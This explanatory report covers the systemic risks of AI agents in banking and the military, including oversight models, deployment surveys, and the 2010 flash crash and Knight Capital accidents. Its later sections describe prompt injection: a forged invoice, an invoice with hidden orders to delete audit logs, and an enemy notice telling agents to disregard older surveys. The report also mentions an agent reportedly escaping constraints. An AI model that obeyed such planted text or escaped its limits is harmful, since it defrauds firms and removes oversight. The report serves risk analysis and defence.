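# Systemic risks of agentic AI in financial services and defence

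## AI agents, systemic risk and human oversight

Agentic artificial intelligence (AI) consists of one or more AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions, such as using software, placing orders or instructing other agents. Most of the agents relevant to banks and armed forces today run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Banks, investment firms and armed forces are giving these agents work that staff used to do and, in some cases, the authority to act without prior human approval.

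AI agents can interact in ways that nobody intended, and their human supervisors can lose the time, information or habit that supervision requires. Both dangers predate language models. Much of the hard evidence comes from older, simpler automation in stock exchanges and missile batteries, while evidence about groups of language-model agents still comes largely from experiments and simulations.

### The agent loop

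An agent works in a loop. A person sets a goal, and the language model at the agent's core turns it into a plan and picks a first action that its tools allow, such as a database query, an email or a payment instruction. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which revises the plan and picks the next action. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, hits a limit on time or money, or hands the matter to a person. Engineers call the software around the model "scaffolding". Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a commentary on military AI, lists the scaffolding's parts as "tools, memory, planning loops".

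A finance director at a mid-sized company might tell a payment agent to pay every supplier on time and keep at least £200,000 in the current account. The agent reads the invoices, checks the balance and schedules the payments. If a customer then pays late and the next supplier payment would take the balance below the minimum, the agent might move money from a savings account, delay paying an invoice that isn't due for another ten days, or ask a supplier for more time, even though nobody wrote a rule for any of these actions. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists agentic payments among the emerging uses of AI.

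A military planning agent follows the same steps with different tools. A staff officer asks it for a plan to get fuel to a forward battalion by dawn. The agent looks up stocks and roads, drafts a route and tests it in a movement simulator, which shows that one bridge cannot carry the trucks. The agent drafts a longer route, or requests lighter vehicles from another unit's logistics agent, and passes the revised plan to the officer. The officer still issues the order, but if the agent has requested vehicles, it has already acted and may have tied up vehicles that someone else needed.

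A trading algorithm with fixed rules might sell 1,000 shares whenever the price falls 2% in an hour. A supervisor can read that rule, list everything the program can do, and check that the same input always gives the same output. The program can still do enormous damage, because it acts fast and keeps applying the rule after it has stopped fitting the situation. A language-model agent, by contrast, can take any action its tools permit, and may respond to the same instruction with different steps on different days. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, separates deterministic agents, such as a heating controller, from probabilistic ones, whose actions have outcomes nobody can predict. Some trading programs learn their strategy from data and fall somewhere between a fixed rule and a language-model agent.

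A chatbot gives its answer to a person and stops, so a mistake has no effect until somebody relies on it. An agent carries its mistake straight into its next step. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describe a change from a "passive, supportive tool towards an active executor". The difference is small in practice, because the same model can serve as either. A chatbot that gains the ability to send email has become an agent, perhaps without anyone in the firm having decided that it should.

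### Systemic risk in finance and in defence

The term systemic risk comes from finance, where, as Darius and colleagues note, it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. One bank's losses on bad loans become a systemic problem if its failure leaves other banks unpaid or frightens their depositors into withdrawing their money. More generally, systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads beyond the firm or unit where it began and disables or endangers the wider system. Darius and colleagues extend the idea to any combination of people and technology, but stress that the form of the risk depends on the domain. For example, a virus that attacks a power network can cause an almost instant blackout, whereas a gas network hit by the same virus still has gas in its pipes.

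Systemic risk needs its own meaning in defence, and it has at least two. The first is an error that spreads between units. For example, one headquarters' planning agent might enter the wrong position for a friendly company in a shared map. Agents in neighbouring units would then plan supply runs and artillery fire around that position. They would receive it as data, with no sign that it began as another agent's guess, and it would look better established as more plans relied on it.

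The second meaning of systemic risk is escalation between states. Two rival states might each use an agent that recommends readiness levels, with the same cautious instruction to stay one level above the other side. If the other side's readiness stayed fixed, an agent following this instruction would recommend a one-level increase and then stop. But when both agents follow it, each increase leads to another, because both sides cannot be one level above each other. Readiness climbs to the top of the scale even though neither government wanted a crisis. The wider system here includes the adversary, and there is no equivalent of an exchange or central bank with the power to halt both sides.

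### How safe agents can be unsafe together

The same thing can happen in a market among firms that have no quarrel with each other. Suppose five funds hold the same bond, and each has an agent that limits losses by selling a tenth of the holding when the price is 2% below the morning's level, and another tenth at each of 4%, 6% and 8%. Each sale by one fund lowers the price by half a percentage point, and no buyers step in. When a fund tests its agent alone, bad news takes the price down 2%, the agent sells once, the price settles 2.5% down, and the agent passes the test. When all five agents run on the same day, the same news makes all five sell, which takes the price 4.5% down. That crosses the second trigger, and the next round of sales takes it to 7%. After two more rounds the price is 12% down, although the news alone lowered it by only 2%.

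No agent malfunctioned, and none communicated with another. The first round of selling is correlated behaviour, which means that agents act alike because they share models, data or instructions, without observing one another. In the later rounds, the agents affect one another through the price. Darius and colleagues describe the general pattern as a loop between the parts and the whole that carries only reinforcing signals, with nothing to dampen them, and regard it as a potential source of systemic risk. They stress that the whole can behave badly even when each part behaves well.

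In the example, the shared rule is written down, so a regulator who collected the five rulebooks could find it. Language-model agents may have no such rulebook. Five firms could give differently worded instructions to agents that run on the same model, and the agents could still make the same sale at the same moment.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the UK financial system, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could amplify market volatility and strain firms' access to cash if many of them respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A year earlier, Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, emphasised speed. She told Reuters that the new risks arise primarily from "the ability for something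 to be done at pace", in an interview published in The Star as *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Both regulators were warning about what could happen, and neither was describing an accident that language-model agents had caused.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, provides a useful classification of failures in multi-agent systems. It sorts them by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

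Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. For example, two logistics agents in one division both aim to keep the front supplied, but both assign the same trucks. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. The two readiness agents are an example, as are the five funds, each of which limits its own losses even though all five would have done better if they had all sold slowly. Collusion is cooperation that only the colluders want, especially in markets, where sellers are supposed to compete. In algorithmic collusion, agents learn behaviour that keeps profits above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners.

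Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that the group has but no single member does), and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents. Destabilising dynamics are the main factor in the bond example, and network effects are the main factor in the example of the mistaken map position. Hammond and colleagues also count failures that strike many agents at once because the agents are alike as network effects.

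Their most important argument is that perfect alignment, in which every AI system does what its owner wants, would not prevent conflict, because agents that faithfully serve owners with opposed interests will act on those interests. This argument seems sound, and it matters most in defence. However, the classification gives little indication of how often such failures occur. When Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025, systems of many advanced agents were rare or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, and developers tested their systems one at a time. A firm that tests its agent alone will get the same reassuring result as the bond fund.

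### Human in, on and out of the loop

The usual response to these risks is human oversight, which can take three forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene until the system has finished, either because its designers chose that or because it acts too fast.

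In each arrangement the supervisor needs information, time, understanding, authority and a working means of intervention, but how much of each is enough varies a good deal between arrangements. Among the means of intervention in the table, a kill switch is a control that lets a person or authority stop a system at once, and a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when it crosses a set limit.

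| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed action, the evidence for it and the alternatives | A live view of what the system is doing | Test results before the run, records after it |
| Time | Enough to check each proposal | Enough to notice trouble and stop it before the harm is done | Enough to set limits beforehand and to review before the next run |
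| Understanding | Of the case, well enough to reach a separate judgement | Of what normal activity looks like | Of how the system may behave in conditions the tests left out |
| Authority | To refuse, without blame for the delay | To halt the system without asking permission | To set the limits and to withdraw the system |
| Means of intervention | A refusal that really blocks the action | A kill switch, and a safe state to stop in | Limits that work without a person, such as a circuit breaker |

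The time available for human oversight is easy to calculate, and firms could calculate it more often. If a payment agent proposes 600 payments in an eight-hour day to one reviewer, the reviewer has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks, so the oversight is only nominal. If the agent instead makes ten payments a second without prior approval, and a supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice a fault and stop it, 300 payments will have gone out.

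Understanding is harder to secure because an AI system's success at one task is a poor guide to its performance on the next. Nichols cites results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A supervisor who had watched the robotics runs would have had no reason to check the ten-second task. Even a supervisor with every item in the table may approve out of habit because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong.

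A single supervisor also cannot detect the risk that arises when agents at different firms act alike. Even if each of the five bond funds had an attentive person on the loop, with a live screen and a kill switch, each supervisor would see only an agent following its approved rule within its approved limits. Four other agents would be doing the same, which would justify a halt, but that information would be on screens in other firms.

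### What financial firms have deployed

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October, has the fullest recent figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the levels of autonomy. The last two columns below add the percentages converted into numbers of firms and an interpretation of each level in terms of the human's place in the loop.

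| What the agents do | Share of full-survey firms | Approximate number | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | 84 | A person decides |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | On the loop or out of it, inside the rules |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | In the loop for those actions only |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 | On the loop at most |

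The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds of agent. They are percentages of firms, so they don't measure how many decisions agents make or how large those decisions are.

The 46% of firms with agents that act within predefined rules deserve more attention than the 2%, about two firms, that led most press coverage. The agents that passed their test in the bond example were of this rule-bound kind. The present danger is small because of the work that firms give them. The most common agents help with coding and office productivity. Only 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers, and no more than 9% use them, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs,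 Citadel and Bridgewater are among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own. That restraint applies to the newer systems, since trading programs with fixed rules have placed orders for decades.

The survey's findings on the conditions for oversight are less reassuring. Of the firms in the full survey, 94% had firmwide policies, principles or standards on AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Such dependence is a common cause of correlated behaviour, and it exists before firms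 deploy trading agents.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's April report, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), surveyed 628 organisations: 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms), 149 traditional institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. That 93% is far higher than the Bank of England's 2%, probably because the surveys asked different questions. A firm whose agent files expense claims within set rules has given it some autonomy and would count towards the 93%, but it would fall well short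 of the Bank's top category. The three surveys also differ in date, country and type of firm, which makes them a poor basis for measuring growth.

In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms ranked loss of human oversight as a top risk. Sixty per cent of traditional institutions, but only 42% of regulators, were concerned about loss of oversight combined with "collective forgetting", in which staff lose skills they no longer practise. One might expect regulators to be the more concerned group. A plausible reason they are not is that institutions can already see the problem in software engineering, their most mature use of AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that the volume and speed of AI-written code make traditional manual review increasingly ineffective.

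### What armed forces have deployed

No armed force has published a comparable survey of agents by level of autonomy. The best public numbers concern GenAI.mil, the platform through which the US Defense Department has offered commercial language models to its workforce since December 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a higher figure from a senior official, more than 2 million users in a single week. The 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, since Fortune (2026) had already reported it three weeks before.

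The platform lets staff build agents as well as chat. Its Agent Designer tool requires no programming, because users describe the task in ordinary language. Google Cloud, which supplies the tool, presents it as a way to automate repetitive administrative work on unclassified material, such as drafting notes for meetings. Staff had built 100,000 agents by late April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By late June the department's digital and AI office, CDAO (2026), was counting hundreds of thousands. These totals count agents that staff have created or deployed. Many may be little more than saved instructions that one person tried briefly, and the department has not said how many are in regular use.

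The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* mentions agents that draft after-action reports. This is office work, where mistakes are easier to correct than in operational use. A colleague can correct a draft report the next day, and no enemy is trying to corrupt it in the meantime. An agent that helps to plan an operation works from incomplete reports, some of which the enemy may have falsified, and its user may have only minutes to check its output. Once a unit has moved or fired, it is too late to correct the plan.

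Office use of AI still matters for oversight because it forms habits. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told DefenseScoop about a team that had lost staff and owed Congress a report. He told the team to use GenAI.mil, and a week later its members called the result their best report in five years. They may have been right, but they were judging their own work, and the loss of staff had left fewer people to check it.

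The separation between office and operational use is also narrowing. According to Harper, Mazol said the department would put the same class of models on its secret and top-secret networks. Operational staff already have their own AI system, Maven Smart System, which supports military targeting and has more than 100,000 users. There is less evidence of operational use beyond these systems. Rickli and Knappe see roles for agents in intelligence, planning, logistics and decision-making, but judged in April 2026 that many real-world applications were still experimental.

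Some officers want to go much further. Nichols argues that the department should organise agents as subordinates under a human commander, test them on real missions, and let them continue within the commander's intent when the commander is out of reach. In the terms used above, the human is out of the loop while contact is lost, but the commander remains answerable for what the agents do. His proposal does address the table's last column, since it emphasises qualifying agents beforehand and human ownership of the risk. However, he draws on experience from a home project in which several dozen agents look for underpriced computer hardware, with no enemy jamming the link and no opposing force of agents.

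## The 2010 flash crash and the 2012 Knight Capital failure

The closest precedents for these dangers are two accidents in US share trading. The programs involved followed fixed rules and, unlike AI agents, could not plan or read. Exchanges keep a record of every order, so investigators could reconstruct both accidents almost second by second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in under five minutes and soon recovered, without any news that could explain either movement. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) jointly wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds its own study of the trades made by each trading account. All times below are New York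 time.

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market, or to protect against losses without selling their shares. Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already held. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) identify the company as Waddell & Reed.

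The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume normally helps to avoid flooding a market, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. The first buyers that afternoon included long-term investors, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade very fast and hold little at any moment) and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

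High-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they were willing to hold and began selling them, largely to one another. CFTC and SEC staff found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades counted as volume although they brought in no new buyers. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the fund's program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the target would double to 3,600. The program actually sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

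By 2:45:28 outstanding buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, testified that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buy and sell prices, usually a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. The exchange's circuit breaker then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. Prices steadied at once and began to climb. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

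Some shares fell much further, and kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and these orders reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

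Accounts of the crash often mention a loss of nearly $1 trillion (e.g. UC Santa Cruz, 2016). This was a temporary fall in the market value of shares, and most of it reversed within half an hour. The investors who stood to lose money were therefore those who sold in the worst minutes, although the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) responded to the official findings by playing down the fund's order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. However, the program's rule would produce a share of just under 9% in any market, whether healthy or collapsing. Volume is also a poor measure of how much selling the market can absorb when traders are passing the same contracts around.

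A better measure is how much the middlemen were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, over the four days they studied, high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, far more than the middlemen would take on without a large fall in price.

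Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether fast traders behaved unusually during the crash by measuring, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, and comparing the results with the previous three days. The market makers' pattern changed, but they found little evidence that the high-frequency traders' pattern did. Just before the price rose on an ordinary day, high-frequency traders accounted for 58% of the buying that took up sellers' existing offers, against 34% at other times, which suggests that they were profiting at slower traders' expense by buying at outdated prices. During the crash, high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further. As with the five bond funds, programs can make a crash worse by doing what they do every day. The study shows only correlation, and the official report drew on an early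 version of it, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it by spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. His program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see them but would rarely trade against them. On 6 May it ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the market.

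Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and admitted that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance on the day of the crash. A court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million. In January 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention and no further jail time because of his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported.

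Sarao's guilty plea established that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book millisecond by millisecond in a draft written before the plea. They found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the official explanation. They could not rule out that some algorithms were designed to detect such orders and stopped trading because of them, since outsiders cannot see the algorithms' code. On this evidence, a large order in a thin market is the most likely trigger, and Sarao's orders were at most one of the conditions that made the market fragile.

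The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Prices recovered immediately after the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving increasingly late as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the reports as late, and prices began to rise almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted their data, then returned once they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary. If they are right, a pause will help less when traders' data are still wrong at the end of it.

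### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician left one server out of a software update. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split a customer's large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg without it. Power Peg could still send orders, but it would no longer stop after filling the parent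 order.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A flag is a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Reusing it was safe only if every server had the new code, but the technician updated only seven of Knight's eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set up these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The seven updated servers then handled orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it could not send this information to the router.

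Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74.

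Knight had people on the loop, and 45 minutes is a long time for a supervisor to respond. Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the opening. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In the terms of the earlier table, they had time but lacked information, understanding and a ready means of intervention.

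The two accidents call for different remedies. The flash crash arose from interactions between firms, and Waddell & Reed's selling program, like the bond funds' agents, would probably have passed if tested alone. Knight's failure occurred inside one firm, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented it. Knight took the heaviest loss, but other traders also bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

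### Price bands, market halts and pre-trade limits

US markets now have safeguards at three points: the individual share, the whole market and the broker's connection to the exchange.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands for single shares | The best offer falls to the lower band or the best bid rises to the upper one, typically 5% from the recent average price for large companies and 10% for others | Traders have 15 seconds to clear the order at the band, or the share pauses for five minutes |
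| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | A 15-minute halt at either of the first two levels (before 3:25 p.m.), and no more trading that day at the third |
| Pre-trade limits | An order would exceed a credit or capital limit, or looks mistaken or duplicated | The broker's system rejects the order |

After the flash crash, exchanges first tried simple pauses for single shares and then replaced them with price bands, according to the SEC. The bands move with the average price over the previous five minutes. A large company's share with an average of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Exchanges and a brokers' regulator run the scheme through the LULD Plan Operating Committee, whose *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 10,763 pauses in 2025, about 43 per trading day. Only about 11% of the cases in which a price reached a band led to a pause. The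 exchanges told the SEC in 2026 that the bands had reduced the harm from sudden price moves, which is plausible, although they were judging their own scheme.

Market-wide halts already existed in 2010, but the first one required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the index fell slightly less than that during the crash. Exchanges later lowered the first trigger to 7%, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) set out the exchange's request to make the newer rules permanent.

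The SEC adopted the main rule on pre-trade limits in November 2010, before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders beyond set financial limits before they reach the market. It also requires an annual review and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but it later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

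### What changes with language-model agents

All of these safeguards act on orders and prices, whatever produces them, so they can constrain AI agents without anyone needing to understand the model's reasoning. A broker's $10 million limit blocks an $11 million order whether it comes from a language-model agent or a fixed program. An aggregate limit that actually blocked orders would have contained Knight's loss even if nobody had found the fault.

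The case for pauses is weaker. A pause helps if it brings in new buyers or gives traders time to reconsider. Agents that run on the same model might reread the same news during the five minutes and return with the same orders. Human supervisors could use the time if they are at work. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows for overnight price bands of 20%, with no automatic pauses, from a planned start on 6 December 2026. An exchange can still halt trading in a share overnight. A pause also needs somebody with the power to impose it, which limits the comparison some writers draw between flash crashes and accidental war.

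Price bands also work less well if a blocked trader can turn to another market. A simple program that cannot sell a share below its band will wait or stop. A language-model agent with tools for several markets and a goal of reducing the firm's exposure by the end of the day might instead sell options, which the price bands for shares don't cover. Each order could be legitimate, but the selling would still spread to another market, as it did through the arbitrageurs in 2010.

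Pre-trade checks work best on visibly abnormal orders. Knight's router sent floods of duplicates, which a simple check could have caught. An agent that misreads a company's accounts might send modest, well-formed orders in the wrong direction all day. A financial limit would cap the loss, but nothing in the orders would reveal the mistake. Faults would also be harder to find by comparing copies of a system. At Knight, one server behaved differently from the other seven, which was a strong clue, but language-model agents can differ from run to run even when nothing is wrong.

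Agents built on language models are generally too slow to join high-frequency traders in trading contracts back and forth within seconds. They could more easily do what the mutual fund did and decide how to carry out a large sale. In 2010 the fund chose a program that set its selling pace by trading volume and ignored price. An agent with access to the same program could make the same choice. A firm can guard against this with a simple check that rejects any large sell order without a minimum price. No such simple check exists for an agent that moves bank deposits, because its instructions never pass through an exchange or a broker's order limits.

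## How agent systems fail inside a single organisation

AI agents can send a bank's money to the wrong place even when they have no contact with a market or another firm's agents. Suppose a bank uses five agents to pay its suppliers. A reading agent extracts the details from each invoice, a supplier agent checks the company against the bank's approved list, a payment agent prepares the transfer, a reviewing agent approves it, and a records agent enters it in the accounts. Each agent passed when the bank tested it separately.

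### One forged invoice

A fraudster emails a bank an invoice for £18,400 that appears to come from a furniture company the bank has used for years. Everything on it is correct except the account number, and the fraudster has added a line at the bottom claiming that the company has changed banks.

The reading agent passes on the amount and the account number, with the note "supplier has changed banks". The only evidence for this is the invoice, but the note leaves that out, so the supplier agent treats the claim as fact. The supplier agent finds the company on the approved list, sees that the account numbers differ, and replaces the listed number with the new one. It then reports "supplier verified". The payment agent compares the invoice with the list and finds that they agree.

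*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in an experiment with a chain of forecasting agents. The later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

The supplier agent only needed to read the approved list. The bank gave it the same login as the staff who maintain the list, because that was quicker to set up. This excessive permission did the most damage, because the agent used it to overwrite the bank's only reliable record of the right account.

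The fraudster could have improved the odds of success by using prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a hidden line in the invoice might pass for an order from the finance department. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), from the industry group European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), describes an invoice with hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. That attack would work only if the agent had permission to delete logs.

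The bank had also set a poor goal, to pay every invoice within one working day. A phone call to the furniture company would have exposed the fraud but might have delayed payment past the deadline, and the instructions did not rank a wrong payment as worse than a late one. In 2026, AI laboratories reported cases of agents acting outside their assigned tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites one at OpenAI as a possible example of an agent escaping constraints that hindered its goal.

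The reviewing agent runs on the same model as the others and reads the same invoice and altered list. The two match, so it approves the payment. The records agent then enters the transfer and saves the new account in the agents' shared memory as the supplier's usual one. The agents will now see the next forged invoice as routine and a genuine invoice with the old account number as suspicious. Memory can also become corrupted without a fraudster. EFR describes a credit agent that compares new applications with its own past rejections, and so settles into an ever narrower pattern of decisions.

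The bank learns of the loss when the real furniture company asks for its money. As with the bond funds, testing each agent alone would not have revealed the problem. Reed and colleagues point out that combining technologies from several suppliers can create a risk that stays hidden until the regulated firm starts using them. If the bank had bought its five agents from five vendors, no vendor would have seen the whole chain.

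The same weaknesses would appear in military logistics. Suppose one agent reads reports about ports, another checks that a port can take a supply ship, a third books the ship and a fourth records the booking. An enemy posts a false notice online saying that dredging has deepened a harbour, and adds text telling agents to disregard older surveys. The first agent only needs to read the army's port database but can also edit it, so it enters the new depth. Staff asked for the fastest delivery and forgot to ask for a confirmed depth, so the booking agent chooses this harbour. The checking agent, which runs on the same model, reads the same notice and approves, and the false depth stays in memory for the next operation. In an intelligence workflow the error might last longer, because a summary that wrongly describes an enemy depot as empty would not prompt a complaint, as a missed payment to a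 supplier does.

### How often teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups: flaws in the design of the system, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Many of the systems included a checking agent, but its checks were often superficial, such as confirming that a program compiled but not that it worked as intended. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal to one system, task success improved by 15.6%. The bank's reviewing agent has the same defect, because it checks that the payment matches the invoice but not that the bank owes money to that account.

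The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rates are probably too high for current ones. The rates also don't show whether a single agent would have done better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing one agent with four arrangements of several agents. The comparison covered 260 combinations across six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

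The results depended heavily on the task. On work typical of a junior financial analyst, a single agent scored 0.349 on average, and a team with a coordinator scored 0.631. This work was easy to divide, since one agent could read regulatory news, another company filings and a third material on operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Paying an invoice is financial work, but its structure is closer to the planning task, so the analyst result is weak evidence that a chain of payment agents would do well.

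| Arrangement | Average success over all tasks | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error factor in the run records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, with their outputs joined unchecked | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
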